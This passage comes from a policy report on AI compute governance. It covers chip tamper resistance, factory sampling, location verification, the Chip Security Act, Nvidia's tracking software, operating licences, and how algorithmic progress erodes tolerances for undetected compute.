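- **Commercial companies** want to avoid fees or reporting duties. They mostly look for weaknesses in software and in the logic that checks licences, and existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle stop them.
- **Well-funded groups that aren't states** can also attack selected chips physically if they operate in a permissive country. Some of the equipment is commercially available.
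- **States** have laboratories that can examine and alter a chip's circuits. Ansari thinks that even states could not plausibly afford to do this to thousands of chips, and is more worried that they would corrupt the supply chain, so that a whole production run left the factory with a hidden weakness.

In the cost formula, a corrupted supply chain resembles a shared flaw, since F may be very high but a is close to zero.

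Ansari concludes that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. Tampering should cost actors in the first two tiers more than complying would, and it should leave traces when a state does it. This approach is modeled on that of the IAEA, which tries to detect diversion of nuclear material rather than make it physically impossible.

This is a reasonable standard where inspectors can examine chips at random. If a state has a million chips and has physically altered 16,000 of them, the sampling formula used earlier shows that inspectors have a 90% chance of picking an altered one if they examine about 144. If only 160 are altered, they would have to examine about 14,300. Tamper evidence is therefore much more useful when an attacker needs many chips. (Both figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip, which a good laboratory could make difficult.)

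Inspections also have to reveal tampering in time to stop a forbidden run. Suppose inspectors visit every 90 days, laboratory examination takes 30 more, and a state starts a forbidden run on altered chips the day after a visit. The other states learn of it about 120 days into the run. If the run takes 180 days, they have about 60 days left to stop it.

An export control may not involve any inspections. A smuggled chip in a Chinese data centre could show obvious signs of tampering, but no American inspector would be allowed in to see them. Inspections are easier in Malaysia or Singapore, where the chips are supposed to be, but BIS has little money for them.

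Evidence of tampering is also useless when a state openly leaves an agreement. Only tamper resistance can then keep the chips locked, and it may not do so for long. Under the assumptions above, a thousand technicians could unlock 32,000 H100s in about two months, and those chips could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in another three. A flaw shared by all the chips would eliminate the two-month delay, and exploiting a software flaw might leave no physical trace. So Ansari's standard suits domestic law and secret treaty violations, but export controls and open withdrawals require chips that actually resist tampering.

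### Checking chips at the factory

To protect the supply chain, Aarne and Petrie would have international staff watch production, and would send finished security processors to randomly chosen testing facilities. They would also subject about one device in a thousand to much more thorough tests. If inspectors choose devices at random at a rate p, and n of the devices are bad, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad device is

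1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With a rate of one in a thousand and a batch of 1,000 bad devices, this is 63%. (The paper's footnote describes the formula as the probability that no bad device is sampled, which reverses it. That probability is the other 37%.)

At the same rate, inspectors would have a 90% chance of sampling at least one bad device if there were 2,300, and would almost certainly sample one if there were 16,000. If there were 160, the chance would be only 15%. To raise that to 90%, inspectors would have to test about one device in seventy, or roughly 143,000 a year if the factories made ten million.

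Inspectors can sample a bad device without recognising it. Aarne and Petrie suggest saving money by doing the most expensive tests, such as detailed imaging of the circuits, on only part of the sample. If inspectors imaged a tenth of the sample, they would have about a 10% chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 devices with a defect that only imaging reveals.

The proposal would also give each customer a random selection of devices. If 1,000 bad devices were scattered among ten million, a customer who bought 100,000 would receive about ten of them, so corrupting a batch would be of little use to a state that couldn't also control where the devices went.

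These tests compare each device with the approved design, so a device made perfectly to a flawed design will pass. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose letting outside security researchers obtain random samples to attack. The researchers might find shared flaws before an enemy does, and their results would also give verifiers some evidence about the real values of F and a.

### When one chip is enough

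Aarne and Petrie point out that the number of chips an attacker has to subvert depends on the attacker's aim. Breaking a rule on AI development takes many chips, while breaking a rule on how people use or fine-tune a model may take only a few, though doing so on a large scale would take more. Extracting a powerful model from the protected system may take just one chip.

A tolerance for undetected compute is therefore the wrong target for preventing model theft. Someone who has copied a model can run it on chips that have no governance mechanism. At the price used earlier, training with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $70 million, while subverting one chip costs about $1 million (first row of the table). A verifier who set the tolerance at 16,000 chips might not investigate one subverted chip.

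A thief might need several chips. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about ten times the memory of an H100, so its owner would spread it over several. But even twenty chips would be far below any tolerance in this report's examples. Protecting the model depends on making F high and on ordinary security, such as limiting who can enter the building and how much data can leave it.

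### Checking a chip's location

The simplest proposed mechanism only establishes where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, so it can't be in China.

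A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server but can't make the reply travel faster than light, so the chip can appear farther from the server than it is, but not closer. Using several servers narrows down the chip's position. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two warehouses in the same city. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

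The method can't locate a chip that is switched off, as smuggled chips are during shipping. It also can't locate a running chip whose owner has disconnected it from the internet, and a training run inside one data centre doesn't need the internet. The verifier knows only that the chip has stopped replying, which also happens when a chip breaks or goes into storage. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 registered chips aren't replying in a given week for legitimate reasons. If another 200 weren't replying because they were being smuggled to China, they would be easy to overlook unless someone tracked down all 1,200.

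Copied keys, by contrast, produce false replies. If someone extracts the keys from 10,000 chips, a computer in Malaysia can answer for them after the chips have gone to China. The same cost formula applies. Extracting each key separately might cost more than the smuggling is worth, but a flaw that exposed the keys in every chip of one design would make the whole register unreliable. Even a truthful reply doesn't show what the chip is doing or who is renting it.

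### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The United States is close to requiring some check of this kind. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism on exported AI chips that can reveal diversion. In early December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to agree, approved adding it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

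The Act wouldn't necessarily require location checks by signal, since Commerce could choose on-site inspections or statements from companies instead. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, notes in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March 2026 version refers to "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. That is a reasonable worry, since prosecutors allege that smugglers have already staged dummy servers for inspectors. The same version gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

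The Act also would not stop a diverted chip from working. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that an earlier draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and left more invasive mechanisms to a later study.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill who used to design chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

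Supporters of the bill also point to working prototypes on H100s. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that the trade associations have created a Catch-22 by demanding proof that the technology works at global scale before anyone may deploy it at that scale.

Nvidia has also questioned whether tracking is needed. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that in October the company described the known diversion as insignificant compared with the capacity China already has. This is hard to reconcile with the estimates discussed earlier. ChinaTalk's median for smuggled chips is about 16% of its estimate for all of China's compute. However, Nvidia was referring only to diversion that authorities and journalists had found, which is bound to be smaller than the total.

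A more serious commercial objection is that foreign customers may not trust chips that report to an American company. Beijing summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over American location-tracking efforts and alleged security risks in the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Hoefer argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that the bill is not a viable solution and risks doing more harm than good.

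Nevertheless, Nvidia itself said on 30 November 2026 that it would require its Fleet Intelligence tracking software at "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software began as an optional tool that could indicate which country a chip was in, and Wccftech reported that it had no kill switch. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

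This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it doesn't show that the software can catch a smuggler. The 100,000 chips are probably less than 1% of the AI chips in the world, and they belong to customers who agreed to the monitoring. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia didn't explain exactly how it will verify locations. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) does say the software uses communication delays and server data. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply.

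The design also assumes a cooperative owner. The software runs on the owner's servers and sends readings to Nvidia, so an owner with something to hide can stop running it. In a May 2026 technical post, Nvidia says the service can use cryptography to confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. This feature works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200.

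### Operating licences

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require every advanced chip to have a licence to operate. A licence addresses the main weakness of location checks, because a chip that stops responding eventually stops working.

In one version, which Petrie designed and Ansari describes, each chip tracks how much of its computation allowance is left and stops when none remains. To top up the allowance, the chip generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a licence that includes that number. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits. Because the random number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old licence.

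Petrie would put about 10,000 copies of this lock on each chip, each controlling a different piece of essential logic, so that an attacker couldn't unlock the chip by defeating just one. Each copy needs about 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few if the lock also has to withstand physical attacks, and notes that the copies would lie exposed across the chip without a protective enclosure. Having 10,000 copies also doesn't help against a flaw they all share.

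RAND has described a milder version in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a product that unlocks features of its processors in a similar way. But a million unlicensed H100s would still have the combined speed of 10,000 normal ones, which could in theory complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 290 days. In practice, coordinating so many slow chips would probably waste much of that speed.

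A licence limits how much a chip can compute but doesn't show what it computes. An owner who obtained an allowance for customer service could use it for a forbidden training run. The verifier also can't see what happens to a diverted chip before its allowance runs out, which is another reason to keep each allowance small.

### Sealed guarantee processors

A guarantee processor, meant to reveal what the licence can't, is a second, trusted processor that sits beside the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. All data going into or out of the AI chip passes through it. It counts the chip's operations, keeps cryptographic fingerprints of the data, and signs a record that the owner can show to a verifier. The fingerprints let the verifier check a claim about the training data without seeing the data. If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently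 disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

Because the record accounts for all of the chip's work, the owner could also use it to prove that the chip did not, for example, take part in a forbidden run. A location check or a simple licence can't prove that. The verifier would still learn nothing about work done on chips without guarantee processors. The record would also have to track a run across thousands of chips without counting the same work twice, and somebody would have to decide what kinds of work to forbid.

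Protection concentrated in one enclosure is easier to strengthen than locks spread across the chip, but it also creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor. The designers, Petrie and colleagues, are confident that some version will work, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and say a high standard of physical protection "could take several years".

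In the meantime, a domestic regulator could use the counters that Nvidia already builds into the H100 to record operations, power use and network traffic. Ansari suggests this for countries where cloud providers cooperate, but considers it the weakest option against an adversary. Nvidia designed the counters to help find faults, and firmware can access them.

### Monitoring from outside the chip

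Verifiers can attach their own devices to the building's power supply and network instead of relying on the chip, as in Cankaya's proposal to record network traffic and recompute a sample of it. A flaw in the AI chip wouldn't give its owner control of these devices. Verifiers can also replace the devices when someone finds a weakness in them, and can use them with chips made before the rule.

A state may have fewer devices to subvert, however. If one device monitors a rack of 72 Blackwells, a state could obtain the equivalent of 16,000 H100s by defeating about ninety devices. But the verifier can also spend far more on protecting each device. A budget of $500 per chip would pay for only modest protection inside the chip, but it adds up to $36,000 per rack, enough for a sturdier enclosure and frequent inspections.

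An outside device can't track a chip that leaves the building, so it does little against smuggling unless someone also checks that the chips are still there. It also collects less information than a processor beside the chip would. For example, power readings are a poor guide to what kind of work is running, and Ansari finds that no published study has measured how often other heavy computing would be misclassified as AI training based on them.

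For an agreement between states, outside devices still look like the better starting point. If the states would admit inspectors anyway, the inspectors could check the devices' seals on the same visits. For an export control, where inspectors aren't allowed into the building, the protection has to ship with the chip.

### How much resistance is enough?

For an export control to work, tampering must cost more per chip than smuggling earns. Suppose smugglers make $5,000 on each chip and move 280,000 chips a year, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. With the invented numbers used earlier, the repeated attack would cost about $10,000 a chip and wipe out their profit, while exploiting the shared flaw would cost less than $200 a chip and barely reduce it. A government that wanted the compute badly enough might also pay for either attack itself, even if the smuggling was unprofitable.

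A domestic regulator has an easier task. A company would need to alter about 8,000 H100s and use them for a year to complete a hidden run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the staff who altered the chips could report the company. If the company owned a million chips, auditors who examined 288 at random would have a 90% chance of picking at least one altered chip.

| Objective | What an attacker needs | How hard tampering must be | Prospects |
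|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Chips that keep working after diversion | It must cost more per chip than smuggling earns, even if the attacker looks for a shared flaw | Location checks are feasible soon; operating licences that can withstand physical attack still need research |
| Domestic law | About 8,000 H100s for a hidden run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year | It must leave evidence that auditors can find, and they must be free to look | Good where companies cooperate and auditors can examine chips |
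| Agreement between states | More than 16,000 H100s to break a ban at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 180 days, or more than 160 for a ban at 10<sup>24</sup> | The chips must withstand state laboratories and have no flaw shared by a whole design | Guarantee processors aren't ready; outside devices and inspections could help against secret violations, but not after an open withdrawal |

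## How quickly does a tolerance go out of date?

A ban on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP can tolerate 16,000 hidden H100s if the other states need 180 days to find and stop a violation. Two years from now, the same chips still won't be able to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP within 180 days. But the 10<sup>26</sup> limit is only a proxy for a kind of model that somebody considers dangerous, and developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares the effect to owning more chips.

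If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then

tolerance after t years = tolerance now / g<sup>t</sup>

If the compute needed for a given model falls 3× a year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, and the tolerance would fall from 16,000 chips to about 1,800. At 6× a year, the tolerance would fall to about 440 chips over the same period.

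*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that two problems arise as training a dangerous model takes less compute. Governments have to keep lowering the compute threshold, or the model becomes legal to train. The training run also becomes small enough to fit on clusters that nobody monitors.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

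In 2024, Ho and others compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from test results instead. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. They then assumed that

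capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

where k is how much capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the developer's methods. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6.

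The range around that figure is 1× to 50×, largely because the estimate of k depends on only twelve models. The two older Llama generations imply 4× or 5× a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20×. The researchers don't know why Llama 3.1 differs, and they trust its estimate less.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, using a simpler method. For each of several capability levels, the researcher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least compute so far, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median was 16× a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's judgment was about 60×. The researcher's overall guess for the coming year was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

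Estimates for individual capability levels ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, a spread wide enough to cast doubt on the result. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that the result came from two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When the researcher removed both, the weighted average fell only to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, and the training figures leave out the additional computation that recent "reasoning" models do when people use them. Still, the commenter agreed that 3× was too low for this kind of progress.

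Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates, which range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, and gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6×. The table applies several of these estimates to the same tolerance.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | 16,000 chips become, after one year | After two years |
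|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others (2024) | 3× | 5,300 | 1,800 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 2,700 | 440 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 1,600 | 160 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 1,000 | 63 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 270 | 4 |

After two years, the tolerance would be 16,000 chips at one end of the 2025 range and six at the other. A negotiator can't plan for both, and a cautious one would have to assume a value well above the range's central estimate.

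### Does a hidden cluster gain as much?

The MIRI figures describe catching up with a capability that someone else has already reached. This is easier than reaching it first, because the follower knows it is possible and can train on the earlier model's output. Whether a verifier should use the higher rates therefore depends on whether anyone has already built what the rule forbids.

Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. MIRI's researcher predicted that a year later someone would match its score with about 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and the sceptical commenter predicted 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>. If either forecast is right, the ban would forbid training such a model in 2025, but by 2026 a developer would need only the inspectors'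 approval.

The lower rates are more plausible for a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP if nobody has trained a model above that limit, because a developer who breaks the ban would then have no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

A small cluster may also benefit less from new algorithms than a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same performance at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extended to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the trend gives a total gain of more than 20,000×. But the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so this figure depends on extrapolating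 across five orders of magnitude. If most progress works like this, a hidden cluster confined to small runs would miss much of it. A limit on compute might also slow the discovery of better algorithms.

However, a verifier shouldn't count on small clusters staying weak. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier, where the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000× over the period studied. This probably differs from the LSTM result because the LSTM comparison covers only the design and training method, whereas real developers also use better data. Epoch AI suspects that data, including text written by other models, accounts for much of the measured progress, and a small cluster can use better data too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that developers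 who faced a long-term limit on compute might concentrate on making small runs more effective, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

### Limits that tighten and limits that loosen

An agreement that forbids a fixed capability gets harder to enforce every year. Even a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which tolerates 160,000 hidden H100s over 180 days, would tolerate only 10,000 after two and a half years if the tolerance shrank 3× a year, after about nineteen months at 6×, or after one year at 16×. A search from above stops being reliable at about 10,000 H100s.

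Barnett thinks that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. As a rough illustration, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a year at the working speed used earlier. If progress continued at 3× a year, it could match today's run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about eight years. At 6× it would take about five, which is the length of the pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. (Progress may well slow before then, and a large model might not fit in one chip's memory.)

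The tolerance can also shrink suddenly. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, other states have to worry about every small cluster that could run a copy, and nobody can prove that all the copies are gone.

An export control can tolerate much more undetected compute as time passes, because its tolerance is relative to the compute of the side with more chips, which keeps growing. Better algorithms don't change the two sides' relative positions if both benefit equally. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year. In the earlier example, the United States and its partners added 10 million H100-equivalents in a year and could accept 300,000 smuggled ones. If every term in that calculation grew 2.5× a year, the tolerance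 would be 750,000 after one year and nearly 1.9 million after two, but it would still be 3% of what they added.

Smuggling has been growing faster than that. Epoch AI's median estimate tripled between 2024 and 2025. If smuggling tripled again while additions grew 2.5×, smuggling's share of additions would rise from about 3.6% to 4.3%, so the control would become less effective even as its tolerance grew.

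The comparison is more favourable if the aim is to keep China's best model behind America's best. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4× to 6×. Suppose China could use all of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled by the end of 2025 for one training run. It could match Grok 4's training compute in about 22 days. After two more years of growth at 5× a year, matching the frontier with the same chips would take eighteen months.

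That growth may not last. Part of it has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the leading labs' compute has been growing faster than the world's total. As these labs use a larger share of that total, their growth will depend more on how fast factories can make chips.

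If officials want an export control to deny China a specific capability, such as a model that could run a damaging cyberattack, the tolerance shrinks over time, just as it does under a treaty. Smuggled chips become more useful every year, no matter how many chips the United States adds.

A domestic regulator has to choose between a threshold that follows the frontier and one that tracks a fixed level of capability. Erben and colleagues' recommendation to raise the EU's threshold takes the first approach. If a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP rose with the frontier at 5× a year, it would reach 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> after one year, and the largest cluster a regulator could safely overlook would grow from about 8,000 H100s to 40,000. But if the regulator wants to catch every model as capable as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today, the threshold has to fall. If it fell by a factor of six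 a year, that cluster would shrink from about 8,000 H100s to about 1,300 after one year.

Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. Combined with algorithmic progress of 6× a year, that would cut the cost of matching a $70 million training run to about $8 million after one year and less than $1 million after two. Many more companies could then afford to train a model with a given dangerous capability. A single tolerance can't both rise with the compute used at the frontier and fall with the compute needed to reach that capability.

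### Training across many sites

Splitting a training run among distant sites could also make a tolerance outdated, but the start-ups that Ansari mentions have trained only small models this way. By the formula used earlier, training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, roughly 8,000 times less than training Grok 4 took.

Runs of that size can't show how much efficiency a developer would lose at the frontier. If a scattered run wasted half its compute, the tolerance for a ban at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would double to 32,000 chips, but algorithms improving 6× a year would cancel that gain in less than five months. Developers also have commercial reasons to improve methods for scattered training, since Epoch AI expects some may spread training over more clusters once longer runs stop being useful.

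Scattered training weakens any search for large buildings. Barnett says governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. He warns that a competent adversary might hide the traffic.

Counting chips from the factory doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on the size of the building. But the count has to become more accurate as the tolerance falls. A tolerance of 16,000 H100-equivalents was 0.08% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that stock grew 2.6× a year and algorithms improved 6× a year, the tolerance after two years would be 440 out of about 137 million H100-equivalents, or 0.0003%. Inspectors could track a larger share of the world's chips every year and still fall further behind the accuracy they need.

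Newer training methods also make it harder to judge hidden chips separately from declared ones. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it does. Much of this work is running the model, as *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out, so declared chips that appear to be serving customers could in principle contribute to a forbidden run. Two thousand hidden H100s alone would need about four years to complete 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but if the same state also misused 1.4% of a million declared H100s, the total would reach 16,000 chips. Both therefore have to count against the same tolerance, as in the earlier budget, and finding few hidden chips doesn't justify less careful inspection of declared sites.

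### What if compute is a poor guide to danger?

A deeper objection is that no amount of compute reliably separates dangerous models from safe ones, so even a precise compute tolerance wouldn't precisely limit risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* acknowledges that training compute doesn't track every risk or show exactly how harmful a model may be. Abilities can also appear suddenly as models grow. GPT-3 models could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, when performance jumped. Developers can also make some finished models more capable by letting them compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to their training compute.

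Developers also differ in skill. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that some need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. If inspectors based a tolerance of 16,000 chips on the least efficient developer, the most efficient one could do the same damage with about 260 chips.

But the same paper attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute. Frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, while shared algorithmic improvements contributed a factor of only 7.5. Compute is therefore a reasonable guide to who can build the most advanced models, though a poor one to what a smaller model can do. The difficulty with smaller models is a much bigger problem for a treaty than for an export control, which is meant to limit a rival's overall strength and doesn't need to identify individual dangerous models.

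Regulators could revise the threshold regularly. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission update its threshold but sets no automatic formula for doing so. At 6× a year, a threshold reset every two years would be 36 times too high just before each revision, compared with about 1.6 times if it were reset every three months. A single government can revise a domestic rule or an export control fairly easily, but a treaty's members would have to agree on each change. The lower threshold would also be harder to enforce. Cutting a ban from 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to 10<sup>24</sup> might correctly reflect the danger, but inspectors would then have to look for 160 chips.

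Testing models directly avoids some of the guesswork. A domestic regulator can demand access to a model and regulate it for what it can do, whatever its training compute, but nobody can test a model that a state is training in secret. Tests of published models would also show how quickly the compute needed for a known capability is falling, so officials could revise their thresholds from recent measurements.

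*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, without assuming that every model above it is dangerous. This works well for domestic law because, if the threshold is too low, some harmless developers have to fill in forms and run tests, which is a tolerable burden. It helps a treaty less because members could use a low threshold to decide which declared runs to examine, but they would still need to find the undeclared ones.

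The treaty's best chance of keeping a tolerance valid for longer is to slow algorithmic progress. Barnett argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to restrain AI development for more than a few months. If such restrictions cut progress from 6× to 1.5× a year, a tolerance of 16,000 chips would fall to about 7,100 after two years, instead of 440. The restrictions would have to work from the start, since he considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

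Enforcing them would be difficult and intrusive. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret programme without other states noticing. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a state may not let inspectors into its classified laboratories even if it has nothing to hide. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, interviews with human researchers will reveal much less.
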